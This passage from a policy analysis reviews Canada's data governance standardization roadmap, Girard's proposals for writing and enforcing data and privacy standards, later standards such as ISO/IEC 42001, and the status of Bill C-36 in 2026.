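Survey respondents most often rated trustworthiness and ethics, accountability, and data management governance as very important. None of the three has high priority in the roadmap. The groups may have had good reasons for this, given how the scoring works, but there is little sign that the survey affected their priority ratings.

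The interviews also raised the problem of a community's rights over data, which more respondents would not have solved. The roadmap mostly treats consent as a matter between an organization and a person, but First Nations have their own data principles, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), under which a Nation has rights over data about its people. One interviewee pointed out that the federal Privacy Act protects individuals and would need changes to protect a community. If every Nuu-chah-nulth donor had signed a form permitting further research, that might have satisfied the roadmap's consent standards, but the Nation would still have had no say in the research.

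## Who would write and enforce the standards, and what has been done

The roadmap suggests organizations that could do the work for each gap, but the Standards Council of Canada warns that these suggestions are not conclusive, and none of the organizations had to accept. Between 2020 and 2023, Girard published three proposals of his own for who should write and enforce data standards, but they do not form a single system.

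### A task force of like-minded countries

Girard proposed a Data Standards Task Force in *Standards for digital cooperation*, a CIGI paper from the first half of 2020, and again in a shorter brief that August. In the paper, he asks for governance standards that would help regulators deal with Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. The brief explains in more detail how countries might set up the task force.

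United Nations bodies coordinate the technical rules for civil aviation and shipping, and governments commit to these bodies by treaty. Girard thought a similar arrangement was unlikely for data. A UN panel co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma had acknowledged in 2019 that global standards were missing, but it did not recommend a new body. Girard partly blamed the rivalry between the United States and China.

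He therefore wanted to begin with countries that have similar values. Committees drawn from governments, industry, civil society and universities would write the technical and governance standards. Trustworthy data could then circulate freely among the member countries in a "single data zone". Canada could launch the Task Force through its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, or the ones with the European Union or the Pacific countries.

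Girard's model was the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes voluntary technical standards for the internet. Companies follow them because equipment that doesn't meet them may not be able to communicate with the rest of the network. A common format for harvest data could spread the same way, but a limit on how long a railway may keep the data could not, because a railway that broke the limit could still exchange data with everyone else. Nothing in Girard's brief would oblige a member country to adopt the Task Force's standards.

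Girard does not say who would check compliance. His CIGI colleagues Patrick Leblond and Susan Ariel Aaronson had proposed a similar body, the International Data Standards Board, which would regularly assess whether its member countries were complying. Girard describes their plan but does not give his Task Force the same duty. This is a serious omission, because data would move freely within the zone. If one country did not enforce the rules on secondary use, companies could send it data from all the others.

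Canada and the EU have since discussed a much smaller project, recognizing each other's digital credentials, such as professional qualifications. Jansa (2025), in *Digital Trust and Interoperability Standards and Approaches in Canada*, reports on a workshop that called for a formal agreement to do this. Each side would accept the other's system if it gave equivalent assurance, even if the rules differed. Participants also proposed adding credentials to the part of the Canada–EU trade agreement that lets laboratories on one side test products for the other. These proposals avoid the hardest part of Girard's plan, getting several countries to agree on one set of rules, but they would not create a data zone.

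### A Canadian "New Approach"

Girard turned to Canadian law in *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (July 2023), and explained the plan to a House of Commons committee in 2024 (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said that a statute sets out what people must do and the penalties if they do not, while regulations explain how to comply. He argued that standards from accredited organizations can explain this just as efficiently, but that Canadian law treats them as merely one kind of document that a regulation may cite.

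Girard would amend the Statutory Instruments Act, the federal law on how the government makes regulations, to recognize standards as legal instruments alongside regulations. If companies began selling a new kind of digital wallet, for example, the responsible minister could immediately ask the Standards Council for a mandatory standard. An accredited organization would convene a committee to set the requirements, and the finished standard would have the force of law. Girard wants conformity assessment programs to have the same legal status, so a certification body would probably test the wallets.

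The name comes from the EU's New Approach, a 1985 reform under which legislation sets the essential requirements for a product and regulators ask European standards bodies to supply the detail. The resulting standards are generally voluntary, although the summary of Girard's paper describes them as mandatory. If a manufacturer follows them, its product is presumed to comply with the law. A manufacturer can instead use another method and try to prove that its product complies. A Canadian standard with the force of law would not offer that choice, so Girard would give committees more power than they have in the European system he wants to borrow from.

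The plan could also fail because a minister who requests a standard cannot make a committee agree on one. The EU relied on standards to supply the details of its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules, partly because the standards were late. If Canada passed a law before the standard was ready, companies would have a legal duty without instructions for meeting it.

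The idea has some support in Ottawa. In September 2023, senators Colin Deacon and Yuen Pau Woo invited Girard to brief parliamentarians, according to Deacon's *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making* (2023). Deacon's *A Fix for Canada's Growing Red Tape Problem* also calls for an amendment to the Statutory Instruments Act. Supporters want to avoid cases like the one described in TheFutureEconomy.ca's *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy*, in which federal regulations on secure electronic signatures had gone a decade without amendment and still required expensive, outdated technology. That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of regulations, but a mandatory standard could become just as outdated if its committee stopped revising it.

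### An advisory body for privacy

Girard's September 2023 proposal is milder and would need no new legislation. Girard wants the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners to form a Regulatory Authority Advisory Body. The chief inspectors for electricity, plumbing and gas already use such groups to tell standards organizations what they need.

The commissioners would first agree on priorities, such as a standard for handling requests to withdraw consent. A standards organization would then follow its usual committee process, with a few regulators on the committee. After publication, each jurisdiction could adopt the standard, adopt it with changes or not adopt it, however its regulator had voted. A jurisdiction that adopted it could cite it in a regulation or add it to a list of recognized standards, as Australia does for medical devices. Girard also suggests a privacy code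 with objectives in the main text and approved standards in the annexes.

Girard would have accountants, engineers and auditors check compliance. ISO/IEC 17029, a 2019 standard for bodies that verify claims, formally opened this work to them. For example, a company would claim that it met a privacy standard, an accountant would examine the evidence, and customers could rely on the accountant's conclusion.

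Canada has tried something similar. After the CSA published its privacy code in 1996, one of its subsidiaries offered companies three levels of recognition. A company could declare that it intended to follow the code, have its implementation verified, or register. Parliament later copied the code into law without referring to the accompanying workbook and guidance. Girard concedes that few privacy compliance programs have succeeded in Canada in almost 30 years, and suggests that companies will not invest in them unless regulators take part from the beginning. The 1996 code does not fit this explanation well, since staff from two privacy offices sat on its committee. It seems at least as likely that companies saw little legal benefit in certification.

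The advisory body would also lack the power that makes the chief inspectors effective. Their field inspectors remove uncertified products from store shelves. *Third Time's the Charm*, by the law firm Blakes, explains that the federal Privacy Commissioner acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply with the privacy act. Cabinets, not commissioners, make the regulations that would cite a standard. The commissioners could therefore be unable to make anyone use a standard, even if it was the one they wanted.

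Girard says the commissioners would remain independent because their committee votes would not bind them. A commissioner would still find it awkward to investigate a company that had fully complied with a standard the commissioner had helped to write.

### Objections to standards as a substitute for law

Voters do not choose the members of a standards committee and cannot vote them out. In the C.D. Howe Institute memo *Private Rule-Making Elbows into Global Governance*, Herman (2023) observes that standards increasingly come from the private sector rather than governments. Participation is broad, however. Girard told the House committee that more than 10,000 Canadians help to develop and maintain standards, probably more people than the country has regulators.

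Girard answers this concern in his privacy paper by pointing to the rules for consensus, openness and public comment, and says that governments decide afterwards whether to adopt a standard. The government's decision is the stronger safeguard, and it works for the privacy advisory body. It would not work for the New Approach as he described it to the House committee, because a standard would have the force of law as soon as the standards committee finished it. Girard published the two papers within about two months of each other and does not reconcile them.

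Girard writes that the people who chair committees and working groups "hold the pen", and that a company may get technology it has patented into a standard and then be first to market with it. He wants regulators to take part to make sure that the standard serves public objectives. The Digital Governance Standards Institute, which the members of the CIO Strategy Council created in 2023, has also made its committees more open by working online, and some have grown to more than 100 members. Meeting remotely saves consumer groups travel costs, though they still have to pay for an expert's time.

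Copyright is also a problem. Most standards organizations receive no regular government funding and sell their standards to pay for the work, so people may have to buy a document to find out what the law requires of them. Girard replies that some organizations now let users read mandatory standards online without downloading them, and others give them away. But if the New Approach produced many more mandatory standards, somebody would have to replace the lost revenue.

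Enforcement may be harder for data than for appliances. Regulators do not retest a certified product unless consumers report systematic defects. This works tolerably well for appliances because people notice when one catches fire, but they usually do not notice when a company resells their data. Girard writes that "many believe" certification can work as well for privacy as it has for product safety, but he does not say who believes this or why.

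Following a standard does not guarantee compliance with the law. In 2018 the Standards Council asked a Canadian advisory committee which international standards would help companies comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The committee listed about 20 but warned that they would not be enough. In a later brief, *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety*, Girard writes that although standards for digital wallets, online voting and biometrics have been published or are on their way, civil society "remains highly vulnerable to digital harms".

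### What became of the roadmap

In 2021 the Standards Council of Canada promised an action plan for the 35 recommendations within two years and, with help from Statistics Canada, a dashboard to track progress. It also said work on a second version of the roadmap would begin that year. It expected to carry out the recommendations over five years, a period that ended in June 2026.

The council set up the AI and Data Governance Standardization Program to follow the roadmap. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools* (2025), a call for proposals from the Standards Council of Canada, dates the program to 2022 and gives its purpose as addressing the recommendations and finding new areas that need standards. The 2021 federal budget provided $8.6 million over five years for the council's work on AI standards, according to *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program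 (AI and Data Governance Standardization)* in AI Governance Tracker, an online policy database. This money appears to be separate from the $8.4 million that the government mentioned at the roadmap's launch.

In 2023 the council expanded the original group into an AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. Anil Arora and Philip Dawson stayed on as chairs, and Ashley Casovan, another AI policy specialist, joined them. The group develops standardization strategies, including on Indigenous leadership in the digital economy, which the first roadmap had handled poorly. The Collaborative drew on *Discerning Signal From Noise* (2023), a white paper from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute on how Canada could use AI standards.

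The most visible product is a website, the AI and Data Governance Standardization Hub, which the council and Statistics Canada launched in May 2025. It is a place where people can learn about existing standards, and it is meant particularly for small and medium-sized companies. This is sensible where organizations neglect existing standards, as the roadmap found for interoperability, but it does not supply standards where none exist.

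A second call for proposals suggests that much of the roadmap was still unfinished after four years. The Standards Council of Canada's *Call for Proposals* (2025), which opened that August, offered to fund "standardization strategies" for some of the recommendations. The contracts were to start on 1 November 2025 and last five months, ending about three months before the five-year deadline. A strategy is only a plan, and Girard says that even the faster of Canada's traditional standards organizations need up to a year to write a national standard. A standard based on one of these strategies was therefore unlikely to appear before the deadline unless a committee had already started work.

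The council may have completed other recommendations by then, since the call covers only some of them. Neither call gives a count of completed recommendations, and without a public count, nobody outside the council can tell how much of the roadmap it carried out. Neither call mentions the dashboard or a second version of the roadmap, and it is unclear whether the council finished either one or wrote the promised action plan.

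The budget money for AI standards ran to the 2025–26 fiscal year. In its June 2026 national AI strategy, the government promised to renew the program's funding.

### Standards published since 2021

Standards bodies have at least partly filled some of the gaps. The roadmap's data-sharing group had found no common language for data-sharing agreements, and in 2022 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23751, on how to establish such agreements in cloud computing and distributed platforms. The roadmap probably had little influence on the standard, because given how long standards usually take to write, the committee had probably started before the roadmap came out. The Collaborative's search missed the standard because it took place in 2020, before publication.

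Canada has its own standard for responsible data stewardship, CAN/DGSI 100-7 (2023), which bears on trusted intermediaries. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada* (2026) describes a revision that accounts for AI agents acting as data stewards, clarifies what an organization must disclose to the public and adds a reference on First Nations data sovereignty. The committee revised the standard after three years rather than five, which is closer to the "evergreen" standards that Girard wants. It would also have been hard to foresee in 2021 that a definition would cover AI agents.

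In January 2023, ISO published ISO 31700-1, which sets requirements for building privacy into consumer goods and services throughout their life. The standard is useful to a company designing a fitness tracker, but it focuses on product design, while the roadmap's most specific complaints were about enforcing consent and about machine-to-machine consent.

In 2024, ISO and IEC began publishing the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its second part sets out measures of data quality. Organizations in Girard's data value chains can use the series to describe quality in a common way, but each must still decide which measures matter for its purpose. The roadmap had also named ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as one Canadians should help develop. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023.

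### Federal law in late 2026

Canada still has no general federal law on AI. Bill C-27 would have created one, along with a new privacy act, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*. The current government has not brought the AI act back. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* says the national AI strategy favours targeted legislation over a standalone AI law. Companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001 voluntarily, but there is no federal AI act for the standard to support.

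The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act is still the federal privacy law for businesses. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace it with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The bill would undo the arrangement that Girard calls a "success story" by dropping the CSA's 1996 code and putting the rules directly into the statute.

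Standards could return through the bill's provisions on codes of practice and certification programs. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a new Privacy and Consumer Data Division would approve both. The law firm Gowling WLG says a code would have to provide protection substantially equivalent to the act's. An industry association could presumably build its code around an existing privacy standard. Fasken (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill leaves the criteria for certification to future regulations. The bill also leaves to regulations the frameworks under which people could move their data between companies, and those will need some agreement on formats.

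Like Girard's privacy advisory body, the Division would give regulators a formal say over compliance programs. It would have stronger enforcement behind it, because it would belong to a new commission that could impose penalties, which Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, puts at up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. But the Division would judge a code that others had already written, while Girard wants regulators to take part from the first draft. As a federal body, it would also not bring the provincial commissioners together as he proposed.

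The bill had passed only first reading when the House rose for the summer (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026), and Rijo reported on 19 September that it was still pending. Even if Parliament passes it, companies may wait a long time for an approved code. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes a seven-step process before the reforms take effect.
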